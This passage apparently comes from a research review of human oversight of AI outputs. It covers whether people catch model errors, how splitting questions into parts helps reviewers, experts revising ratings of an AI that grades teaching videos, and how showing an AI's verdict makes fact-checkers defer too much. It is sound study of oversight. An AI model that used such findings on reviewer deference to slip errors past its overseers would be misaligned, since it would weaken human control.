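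That is slightly above the model's 37.7%, but a 0.6-point lead on 122 questions means little. People improved by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from accepting correct answers, and there is no clear evidence that people caught more of the model's errors.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people, which comes closer to step-by-step review. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard expert questions, but did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether someone in it was being deceptive.

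Spotting an AI's error doesn't always lead people to act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its output, with a 10% false-alarm rate. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

The information an AI shows people can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time, compared with about 60% for the AI.

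On those sentences, showing people only the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people deferred to it too much. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident, and a majority of people with the evidence decide the rest, gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

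The benefit disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, their individual accuracy when working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.
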